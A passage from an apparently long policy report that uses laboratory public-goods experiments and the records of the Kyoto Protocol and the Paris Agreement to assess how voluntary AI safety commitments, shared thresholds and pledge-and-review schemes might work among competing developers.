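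### Results with binding commitments

The table gives commitments and investments as percentages of the social optimum, averaged over everyone, including those who stayed out.

| Commitments enforced | Individual | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the negotiation | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Average commitment | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Average investment | 45% | 48% | 83% |

Few people stayed out, despite the temptation. The uniform design had about the same participation as the individual design and nearly twice the investment.

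The tailored design failed mainly because only 43% of its negotiations produced an agreement. When participants agreed, they committed to 87% of the optimum, close to the 89% in the uniform design. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the failures, since most participants said afterwards that they hadn't needed more time.

The uniform and tailored designs differed in their decision rules as well as in how they shared the burden, and the difference in rules explains part of the uniform design's advantage. Participants who joined the uniform design accepted the lowest proposal in advance, so their negotiation could produce a low minimum but could not deadlock. In the tailored design, any participant could veto any list.

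### Results without enforcement

The sessions without enforcement are the better guide to voluntary AI commitments.

| Commitments not enforced | Individual | Tailored | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the negotiation | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Average promise | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Average investment | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Fall in investment compared with enforcement | 11 points | 14 points | 31 points |

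When commitments were unenforceable, the uniform design still did best, but its lead over individual commitments shrank from 38 percentage points to 18, and its lead over tailored ones from 35 to 18. People who made an unenforceable uniform promise invested more (52%) than people who made binding individual (45%) or tailored (48%) commitments.

When individual promises were not binding, people promised more (65% of the optimum instead of 40%) but invested less (34% instead of 45%). Average investment was about half of the average promise, compared with two-thirds in the uniform design. An ambitious self-set target may therefore be a poor guide to what its maker will do. In the tailored design, investment exceeded promises because most groups reached no agreement and their members invested something anyway.

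Some participants invested, which would not have happened if the cheap-talk view described people accurately. Schmidt and Ockenfels point to other experiments in which many people keep promises that they could profitably break. It is less clear that companies would do the same, because an executive who keeps a promise may have to give up a product launch and explain the decision to investors, whereas a student gives up a few euros.

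The evidence without enforcement is also limited. It comes from 36 people in the individual design, 44 in the tailored design and 72 in the uniform design, according to the supplement to Schmidt and Ockenfels. Investment fell by about two percentage points a round in every design, and five rounds are too few to show the level at which it would have stabilized.

The Seoul signatories choose their own thresholds, which matter most for safety, so in this respect their commitments are closer to the individual design than to the uniform one.

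### Equal burdens and burdens set by formula

When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four parties the same wealth and return, the uniform design no longer outperformed the tailored one. With enforcement, investment was 57% of the optimum in the uniform design, 58% in the tailored and 41% in the individual. An equal split is an obvious agreement for equal parties, whether or not the rules require it.

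Participation was also lower, at 63% in the uniform design and 74% in the tailored design, though it was still 83% in the individual design. Schmidt and Ockenfels had expected participation to fall in the tailored design, since better agreements are more tempting to free-ride on, but it fell further in the uniform design. The high participation among unequal parties may therefore not carry over to other settings.

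A uniform minimum can also be a poor way to share a burden among unequal parties. In *The impact of burden sharing rules*, Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014) kept the rule that the lowest proposal applies and varied how the burden was divided. In Magdeburg, 336 students played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Two members of each group received 0.7 from every token contributed to the project, and the other two received 0.3. The software enforced the minimums, and nobody could opt out.

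| Rule | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last five rounds | Earnings of low-return members, last five rounds | Earnings of high-return members, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 5.5 | 3.9 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| Equal minimum, proposed per person | 6.6 | 6.4 | 21.9 | 30.9 |
| Equal minimum, proposed as a group total | 7.3 | 6.8 | 22.1 | 32.1 |
| Separate minimum for each type | 7.2 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 29.1 |
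| Formula that equalises earnings | 9.3 | 9.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

Under the formula, each member proposed a total for the group, and the lowest total applied. Each high-return member then had to pay 45% of that total and each low-return member 5%. For a total of 20 tokens, a high-return member pays 9 and receives 14, while a low-return member pays 1 and receives 6. Both end the round with 25 tokens.

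The formula raised low-return members' earnings by about a quarter, while equal minimums left them no better off than having no rule. High-return members contributed far more under the formula than under equal minimums, but earned about as much because the group's total contribution was larger.

Together, the two experiments suggest that negotiations go better when the parties have to agree on only one number, even if that number imposes different burdens on them. Schmidt and Ockenfels' tailored groups had to agree on up to four numbers at once, while Kesternich and colleagues' groups had to agree on only one because the experimenters had already fixed the formula.

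Real parties would also have to agree on the formula, and they would have reasons to misreport the information it depends on. If one high-return member passed as a low-return member, its share would fall from 45% to 15%. A developer could similarly claim to gain little from industry-wide safety.

The experiment also shows how one reluctant party can lower the minimum for the whole group. When the proposed minimum was the same for each person, proposals averaged about 10 tokens, but the minimum that took effect averaged only 4.2. The problem is likely to be worse in larger groups. If each party independently had a 10% chance of proposing almost nothing, at least one would do so in 34% of groups of four, 47% of groups of six and 81% of groups of sixteen.

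Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2017), in *On the performance of rule-based contribution schemes under endowment heterogeneity*, found that minimum contributions helped less when chance had made some participants richer than others. When participants had earned their starting money, minimums brought substantial gains, largely because people without a rule contributed much less. People's idea of a fair share seems to have depended on how others got their wealth.

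### Whether a minimum discourages people from doing more

A minimum could backfire if people who would have given generously treat it as all that anyone expects of them, an effect economists call crowding out. Some of the earlier experiments that Schmidt and Ockenfels review found crowding out in specific circumstances, but others found little or none. Most found that minimums increase cooperation, whether the participants or an outside authority set them.

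The results from Kesternich and colleagues show a faint sign of crowding out. Over all ten rounds, high-return members gave 7.7 tokens without a minimum and 7.3 when the proposed minimum was the same for each person. In the last five rounds, they gave 5.8 tokens without a minimum and 7.0 with one. The minimum seems to have limited how much they gave early on and then slowed the decline in giving. For AI developers, the risk of crowding out would be greatest at a company that already does more than a common commitment requires and could cut back without breaking it.

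### Parties that stay outside

Free-riding by non-members becomes a bigger problem as the number of potential members grows. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) studied groups of ten in which anyone could join a coalition or stay out. Each additional unit of contribution cost more than the last.

Their theoretical model shows why an ambitious coalition would stay small. Suppose members must contribute the amount that is best for the coalition as a whole. In a common unit, each party's net gain from the public good is then:

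| Coalition size | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 23 | 31 |
| 4 | 28 | 43 |
| 10 | 100 | – |

A member of a four-party coalition gets 28, but would get 31 by leaving if the other three stayed. A member of a three-party coalition gains nothing by leaving, so a coalition of that size is stable. Each of the ten parties would get 100 if they all joined, but selfish parties would form a coalition of only three.

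In the experiment, few people joined a coalition with these demanding terms. Theory also predicted that halving the weight members had to give one another's benefits would double the stable size to six, but in practice no more people joined. More did join when members could propose a minimum and the lowest proposal applied. People seem to have cared about having a say in the terms as well as the cost.

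Even under that rule, some people stayed out, and the inequality between members and outsiders made members less willing to contribute. Groups did better when everyone had to take part. In *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2014) described a trade-off between membership and ambition in voluntary coalitions. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise a similar problem in their own design, because among almost 200 countries some would always insist on a very low minimum. They suggest starting with a small club of major economies. Such a club for AI would have to include every company able to build the most dangerous models, or an outsider could take the lead.

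Changing the voting rule is another way to stop a reluctant party from lowering the minimum. In an experiment by Huber, Hueber and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance or rejection of welfare migration*, each group member proposed a percentage of income for everyone to pay, and the median proposal applied. Contributions averaged 90% of income. But this was a side result of a study on migration, and nobody could leave or refuse to pay, so the rule worked like a tax. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) reports that when people could stay out, there was no significant difference in welfare between unanimity and majority voting, although the voting rule did change the depth and breadth of the coalitions.

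### Matching commitments and side deals

Parties can also make their efforts depend on one another without agreeing on a common level. In a matching commitment, each party promises to add a certain amount for every unit the other contributes. Suppose a unit costs 1 and returns 0.6 to each of two parties. A party that contributes one unit alone loses 0.4. If the other has promised to match it one for one, the other adds a second unit, and the first party gains 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

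Molina, Akçay and colleagues (2020), in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, analysed this idea for two countries with different costs and benefits. Each country first chooses a matching rate and then decides how much to cut its emissions unconditionally. If country 1 cuts a₁ unconditionally and matches country 2 at rate m₁, its total cut is:

A₁ = a₁ + m₁a₂

In equilibrium, both countries emit less and are better off than without the agreement. They do not need to agree on a fair division, because each chooses its own rate. The result depends on both keeping their promises to match, which the model assumes. Molina and colleagues found errors in an earlier proof for larger groups, so whether matching works for three or more countries remains an open question. The researchers did not test any of this on people.

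To match each other's restraint, AI developers would need a way to measure it. The choice of measure matters less when two companies take the same kind of action. One company could match a rival's six-week delay with a delay of its own, but it's harder to say what would match a new safeguard.

A group might also reach an agreement in stages, starting with a side deal between similar parties. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, asked groups of six to cut their combined emissions to a shared target. Each member chose how much of its own allowance to keep. The target became stricter every two rounds, and a group that failed in all eight rounds kept only 10% of its allowances.

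By the fourth round, all groups with equally wealthy members had succeeded, compared with 79% of groups with two rich and four poor members. This gap could be due to chance. Side deals among the rich, the poor or both did not clearly improve the results.

The conduct of the rich members mattered more. When rich members could make side deals, they had agreed to keep at most 62% of their allowances on average in groups that succeeded within two rounds, and at most 73% in other groups. But restraint also encouraged free-riding. Poor members demanded almost four percentage points more for each rich member who had cooperated in the previous round, and rich members demanded almost three points more for each poor member who had done so. If developers behave similarly, restraint by a leading developer could make an agreement more likely while encouraging smaller rivals to ask for looser limits.

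### The search for a single quantity in AI safety

The uniform design requires a quantity that every party can measure the same way and raise or lower. Schmidt and Ockenfels propose a minimum carbon price. A price of $50 a tonne means the same in every country, governments can apply it through taxes or permits, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

AI risk may not add up in this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable model, so a slowdown by a distant follower does not reduce the risk at first. The leader then gains little from a minimum that binds its rivals, and the calculation that turned a loss of 0.6 into a gain of 0.6 no longer holds. The calculation applies better when several developers are close in capability and any of them could soon lead.

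#### Capability thresholds

A common capability threshold would address the danger most directly, but it would affect developers at different times. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on an agreed scale, its rival's scores 70, and both companies promise to stop at 90 until they have better safeguards. The leader must stop immediately, while its rival can advance another 20 points. The rival might prefer a strict limit because it would bind the leader first. But if the least demanding proposal applied, the leader could propose 120 and the rival could not lower it.

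Developers also lack an agreed scale for measuring capability, so two companies could test equally capable models with different tools and reach different conclusions. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI has proposed, would not solve this by itself, because it depends on the test text and on how a model divides that text into pieces. Developers would have to standardise both. Even then, a small model specialised in biology might predict ordinary text poorly and still be dangerous.

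An if-then commitment with a common threshold could nevertheless work like the formula that Kesternich and colleagues tested. Every developer would accept the same rule, which would require more of those with more capable models. Developers with less capable models would then have a reason to join, but the leader would have to accept a larger burden, as the high-return participants did. Those participants earned more because the others also contributed, so a leading developer would need to expect a similar benefit from its rivals' future restraint.

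#### Security levels

Security levels grade a company's protection by the kind of attacker it could withstand, from an amateur to a state. One reason to set a common minimum level is that, if several companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief can choose the worst-protected one, so one company's extra security achieves little until the others catch up. Each company also has its own reason to prevent theft, so it is less tempted to free-ride.

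But the levels only rank defences. Moving up one level may be cheap at the bottom of the scale and, on RAND's assessment, impossible at the top. A company that owns its data centres faces different costs from one that rents them. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have to change their business to adopt a standard against stealing those weights. Even perfect protection against theft would not stop a customer from misusing a model or the model from escaping control.

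#### Share of computing power

A minimum share of computing power for safety research would most closely resemble a carbon price in form. Every developer could promise 10%, so the amount would grow with the company. Schmidt and Ockenfels also suggest that a proportional rule, such as contributions to a climate fund in proportion to national income, may suit some problems better than an equal amount.

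The percentage would be easy to compare, but companies could count different work towards it. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so one company could count this as safety research and another as product development. Outsiders would need access to internal records to tell the difference. At 10%, a company with 1,000 units of computing power would set aside 100 for safety research, while a company with 100 units would set aside 10, which might be too little for some experiments. Other safety work depends more on skilled staff or access to the newest models than on computing power. A developer could also keep to 10% while its models became more dangerous, because the commitment would not limit their capabilities.

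## Experiments on pledges, peer review and uncertain danger points

Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge, and the other parties review its progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether this kind of review makes people contribute more.

### Five players and a hidden danger point

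In the experiment, 195 students in Magdeburg played in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each, so each group had 100 chips. For every chip contributed, each of the five players received €0.05. Each player also had a separate fund of €19, which they could not use for contributions.

Every player would lose €20 if the group's contributions fell short of a danger point. Nobody knew the danger point in advance, because a computerised wheel picked it at random between 50 and 100 chips at the end of the game. A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to lose the money, so contributing only the 25 cheap chips gave no protection. A group that contributed 75 had an even chance of losing the money, and a group that contributed all 100 was safe.

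Between 50 and 100 chips, each additional chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player. Together with the €0.05 return, an expensive chip brings each player €0.45. The contributor pays €1 and so loses €0.55, while the group receives €2.25. Each player would end up with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if everyone kept everything.

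Each player first proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Players then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Targets and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see them, along with each player's contributions. In three versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did so after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or after the second stage. Grades did not affect earnings. A fourth version had no grading.

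### High pledges, lower contributions

In all four versions, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions.

Contributions were highest when the grading came last. Groups in this version gave 19% more than groups without review, or about 69 chips instead of 58, and their average chance of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. Players could not respond to grades given that late, so any effect must have come from expecting to be graded. The result is uncertain, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time if review had no effect (p = 0.112). With only about ten groups in each version, the experiment does not establish an effect, but it could easily have missed a real one. Earlier grading made less difference to contributions,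 and chance could also explain that difference.

Across all versions, groups varied widely:

| Chips contributed by the group | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Free-riders per group in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

The groups in the bottom row were certain to suffer the catastrophe, yet they had pledged an average of 74.5 chips. With one exception, people who pledged little gave little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes gave a lot and sometimes almost nothing. Low pledges therefore predicted contributions better than high pledges did.

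Pledges seem to have worked largely through expectations. Players expected others to give more when those others had pledged more, and they gave about 0.77 of a chip more themselves for each extra chip they expected from the others on average. The first stage then showed them whether their expectations were right. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free-riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in that stage. They found that one or two free-riders almost guaranteed a bad outcome, because conditional cooperators responded by giving less in the second stage. More communication might not solve this problem. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, communication improved results overall but did not sway genuine free-riders.

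The timing of the review also changed what players rewarded. Before anyone had contributed, a higher pledge earned a better grade. Midway through, only contributions affected the grade. At the end, a player who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution. By analogy, reviewers who assess AI developers' safety frameworks on publication may reward ambitious wording, and only a later review can penalise a company for falling short. Self-assessment is a poor substitute for peer review, since players in the final review gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, while their peers gave them 3.6.

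### Pledges that settle who pays

Pledges helped more when players knew exactly how much their group needed. In *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel gave six players €40 each, and each player could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing it.

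In some groups, the rules forced three players to pay €12 each over the first three rounds and the other three to pay nothing. The group then needed another €84. For everyone to finish with €20, the richer players, who had paid nothing so far, had to pay €20 each and the poorer players another €8 each.

| Share of groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 50% | 70% |
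| Unequal players | 20% | 60% |

The unequal groups gained most, because the richer players could use pledges to show that they would make up the difference. All the successful groups eliminated the inequality, while members of failing groups often disagreed about how far to reduce it. Pledges are useful in this game because the players already want to reach the target and mainly need to agree on who will pay. AI developers would be in the same position if they knew how much restraint would keep everyone safe and only had to agree on how to divide it.

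### Pledges that need approval

In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) let either player veto a pair's pledges. Participants in Auckland played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Each player had 12 units, and every unit contributed by either player returned 0.75 units to each of them. In the ordinary game, contributions took effect immediately and averaged 2.6 units. In the review version, both players first saw each other's pledges, which took effect only if both approved. If either refused, each kept all 12 units. Contributions in this version averaged 5.5 units, even counting refused pledges as zero, and did not decline over the 20 rounds.

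If one player pledged all 12 units, the other pledged nothing, and the pledges took effect, the first player would end with 9 units and the second with 21. The first player does better by refusing and keeping 12. Conditional cooperators can therefore make generous pledges without risking exploitation, and free-riders have a reason to offer something. Given how people voted, a pledge of 8 units earned about 25% more than a pledge of nothing.

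Lippert and Tremewan also tried versions in which a refusal left each player with either 6 or 18 units, chosen at random. Players contributed an average of 3.5 units when they learned these amounts before pledging and 3.3 when they learned them afterwards. In all three review versions, players earned about 10% more than in the ordinary game.

Approved pledges took effect automatically, so this design is much stronger than a public promise. An AI developer that announced a slowdown could still abandon it after its rival had agreed to slow down too. The results also come from pairs, whereas with six or sixteen companies, any one could block the agreement, as happened in most of Schmidt and Ockenfels' tailored negotiations.

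Another way to protect conditional cooperators is to start with a low target. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016), in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem*, gave groups of four a common target that began at 10 points out of a possible 100. It rose by 10 whenever everyone met it and dropped to the lowest contribution whenever someone fell short. When players couldn't give more than the target, they earned about 16% more over 20 rounds than players with no target. When they could exceed it, the gain disappeared. In the first round of that version, 45% of players gave more than the target, which let free-riders benefit from their generosity and weakened the threat of a lower target. A company that goes well beyond a common AI safety commitment might similarly reduce its rivals' reasons to keep up, although its extra caution could still make everyone safer.

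### Pledges with penalties and peer evaluation

If parties write their own pledges, they can avoid penalties by promising very little. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested pledges, penalties and peer evaluation separately and together. They recruited 371 participants in Singapore, who played online in groups of three. In each round, a player could produce up to 40 units and earned 12 per unit, unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The chance of disaster for each player was:

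(total production of the group / 100)²

Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. The group would do best at 19.2 units each, which lowers the chance to 33%.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups began to make pledges. Each member promised a maximum for the next three rounds, and the group accepted or rejected the full set of pledges by majority vote. Each member then decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, members who joined and exceeded their pledge paid a penalty of 8 for each extra unit. In others, members also awarded one another reputation points, and a charity planted a tree in the name of the member with the most points. One version combined all three mechanisms.

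| Version | Average production | Average pledge | Joined | Pledged less than they had produced earlier | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added mechanism | 23.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Peer evaluation only | 23.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 25.4 | 85% | 33% | 90% |
| Pledges and peer evaluation | 23.5 | 25.7 | 89% | 16% | 94% |
| Pledges and penalties | 24.0 | 26.3 | 80% | 19% | 98% |
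| All three | 23.6 | 26.0 | 67% | 13% | 96% |

No combination reduced production. Players kept at least 90% of their pledges, but the average pledge allowed them to produce more than people did without pledges. These agreements would have looked successful if judged only by compliance.

Del Ponte and colleagues set the penalty high enough to produce the best outcome for the group if everyone joined and made an ambitious pledge. Players could avoid the penalty by staying out or by pledging loosely. Peer evaluation may have made pledges less ambitious. The share that promised a reduction was 33% without it and 16% with it, though this difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. Players gave fewer points to those who produced more, but losing points did not lead anyone to produce less afterwards.

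A penalty for breaking a self-set AI commitment could have a similar effect, because it would give a developer a reason to write a looser framework. Reviewers would need to judge how demanding a threshold is as well as whether the company has respected it.

### Why a known danger point changes the incentives

In the 2016 game, players knew that contributing all 100 chips would keep them safe, but they didn't know the exact danger point, which lay somewhere below 100. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, isolated the effect of this uncertainty. They put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student 10 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 10 expensive chips worth €1 each. Each player received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group fell short of the danger point.

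Suppose everyone knows that the danger point is 150 chips and each player is about to give 15. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 after allowing for the lost return, but the group then has only 149 chips and the player loses €15. Withholding everything saves €5.25 but leads to the same €15 loss, so nobody gains by free-riding if the others contribute their share. But if the others contribute nothing, one player cannot reach 150 alone and does best by contributing nothing too. The players face a coordination problem, like the assurance game between two firms, and pledges can help them settle on the safe outcome.

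Now suppose that the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of W chips. Withholding one chip near the top of the range no longer makes catastrophe certain. It raises the chance by only 1/W, so the expected loss is 15/W. A selfish player will contribute the last chip only if:

15/W ≥ 1 − 0.05

If the range is wider than 15.8 chips, each player saves more by withholding than they can expect to lose, even though the group as a whole would still gain from contributing enough to be safe. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again.

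The average danger point was 150 chips in all five versions of the experiment:

| Danger point | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
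| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between the second and third rows, at the predicted dividing line. In the second row, the six groups that were not completely safe had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered catastrophe.

The last column shows that the share of students who kept their pledges fell from 98% to 18% as the danger point became harder to locate, even though the students came from the same population and the pledges were equally unenforceable in every version. According to a questionnaire after the game, players inside the dividing line mostly used pledges to signal what they intended to give, while players outside it mostly used them to encourage others to give. Whether a promise is informative or just cheap talk may depend more on the incentives its maker faces than on the maker's honesty.

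The same calculation helps explain the weak effect of peer review in the 2016 experiment. With a loss of €20, a selfish player would have contributed only if the range were narrower than about 21 chips, but it was 50 chips wide. The players in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment knew their target exactly.

Uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be reduces cooperation much less than uncertainty about where the danger point lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* that cooperation survived when players knew where the danger point was but not how much they would lose by crossing it. A player who knows that one chip will decide the outcome has a strong reason to contribute it, whether the loss is exactly €15 or averages €15.

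### Warnings that narrow the range

In practice, people might learn more about a danger point as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether an early warning could restore cooperation partway through a game. The 240 participants, recruited at an Australian university, played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group contributed less than the amount needed to avoid the danger point, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

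Some groups knew they needed $120. The others knew only that the amount lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed this range.

| What the group knew | Average total contributed | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
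| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The wider warning did not help. Players who received the narrower warning contributed significantly more in the last five rounds than players who received none. The rise in their chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant, but each version had only ten groups. Proposals, pledges and contributions were closer to one another when players knew the danger point or received the narrower warning than in the other two versions.

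Even with the narrow warning, many groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the new range, which left them with an even chance of falling short. An average contribution of $22 per person instead of $20 would have made a group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups reached that level.

### AI thresholds with an unknown location

A developer can state exactly where its safety threshold lies without knowing where the danger begins. Suppose, for illustration, that a company would lose 20 in a disaster and gains 0.5 for each additional point on a capability scale. If the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in a 100-point range, the first step into that range adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. The expected loss is 0.2, less than the gain, so the company continues. If better tests halve the range, the expected loss rises to 0.4 and it still continues. It stops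 only if the range shrinks below 40 points. Better evaluations could therefore do more for cooperation than another round of promises, but a modest improvement might not change what companies do.

A common threshold would not remove this problem. If developers agreed to stop at a score of 90, everyone would know when a company had broken the agreement, but each company could reasonably believe that 91 was hardly more dangerous than 90. Fear of disaster would not be enough to stop companies from exceeding 90, so rivals, customers or governments would have to penalize those that did. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change and recommend enforcement, such as trade restrictions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals penalize a violation by racing again, but both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies.

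AI developers face deeper uncertainty than most of these players. Participants who didn't know the danger point still knew the range it could fall in and the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, noted that earlier experiments had treated uncertainty as a known probability. For AI, nobody has established the odds, and the danger may rise gradually or depend on safeguards that change.

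The laboratory results are a rough guide to what companies would do. Most participants were students, and average earnings were small, at about NZ$23 in Auckland and S$10.70 in Singapore. Each person took part in a single session, usually under a pseudonym or a letter, so breaking a pledge had no consequences for anyone's career or future dealings. Frontier developers deal with one another repeatedly and in public, which could make their promises more reliable. But players saw every contribution immediately and exactly, whereas a developer can conceal a model or dispute what counts as a safeguard.

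Companies may find it harder than students did to overcome a reluctance to make sacrifices for a safety margin. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, the margin cost each player about $2. A developer that stopped at the lowest plausible danger point, instead of at its best estimate, might have to give up months of progress while its rivals continued.

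## The record of voluntary targets in climate, chemicals and nuclear power

Governments and companies have run voluntary regimes for decades, with far more money at stake than in any laboratory game. Outsiders have measured some of the results. Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions, American chemical plants report their toxic releases, and nuclear operators count unplanned reactor shutdowns. The regimes differ in who set the target, who could see performance, and what happened to participants that fell behind.

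### Kyoto's negotiated caps

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped each industrialised country's average emissions for 2008 to 2012. The European Union's cap was 8% below its 1990 emissions and Japan's was 6% below. Russia could emit as much as in 1990, and Australia could emit 8% more. The caps were legally binding on countries that ratified the treaty, which makes Kyoto stricter than a voluntary AI commitment, but no country had to join and any member could leave.

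The caps were formally a common commitment tailored to each country. But according to Schmidt and Ockenfels, negotiators could not agree on how to divide the burden, so each country chose its own cap and the treaty recorded it.

Members published yearly emissions inventories that outside experts reviewed, so performance was easy to see. A country that exceeded its cap had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. Canada was far above its cap and escaped the penalty by withdrawing, which it announced in December 2011. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

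*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that stayed in the protocol as full participants complied. Nine of them emitted more than their caps allowed and covered the excess with permits and credits. As a group, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than their caps allowed. But the paper attributes about 2.2 billion tonnes of spare room under the caps to "hot air", mostly from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990, which had already cut emissions when those countries accepted their caps.

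Kyoto may still have had some effect. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012), Aichele and Felbermayr compared countries with and without caps and estimated that the caps reduced domestic emissions by about 7%. They found no fall in the emissions caused by consumption in the capped countries, because imports replaced some domestic production.

### Paris's self-set pledges

The Paris Agreement dropped the attempt to divide emissions cuts among countries. Each country sets its own targets, called nationally determined contributions, but each new target must go further than the last, according to Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026).

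The Paris Agreement's great success was that every country signed it. But only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. By the end of August 2026, the pledges covered 154 countries and 71% of global emissions, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed*. By then, the United States had left the agreement for a second time.

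The pledges are also far too small to meet the agreement's goals. Two UN bodies assessed them in October 2026 using different base years, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| UN body | Base year | Cut by 2035 if countries keep their pledges | Cut needed to stay below 2°C | Cut needed for 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Climate Change | 2019 | 6%, or 9% with conditional pledges | 37% | 60% |
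| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | 2025 | 11–15% | 24% | 45%, with a temporary overshoot |

UNEP's figures come from the summary of its annual Emissions Gap Report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP concluded that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot.

Weak pledges account for more of the projected warming above 1.5°C than broken ones. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP projections of 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges and continue with similar efforts. Full compliance would therefore avoid 0.2°C of warming and leave the world 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, puts the benefit of meeting the 2030 and 2035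 targets at only 0.1°C. Pledges were also too weak in the laboratory groups that Del Ponte and colleagues studied, although players kept them.

Countries also do poorly at meeting their targets. Under current policies, only six members of the G20 group of large economies are likely to meet their unconditional targets for 2030, Mail & Guardian reports. Countries that fall behind face criticism but no penalty. The United States had promised to cut its emissions to 61% below 2005 levels by 2035. It had cut them by only 17% when it abandoned the target, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). In 2025, its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

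The American withdrawal also made the remaining countries look more reliable. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. A year later, the projection for current policies was still 2.8°C, but the projection for pledges had risen to 2.6°C, partly because UNEP no longer counted the American pledge and partly because it had revised past emissions upwards. The gap between pledges and policies therefore narrowed even though policies had not generally improved.

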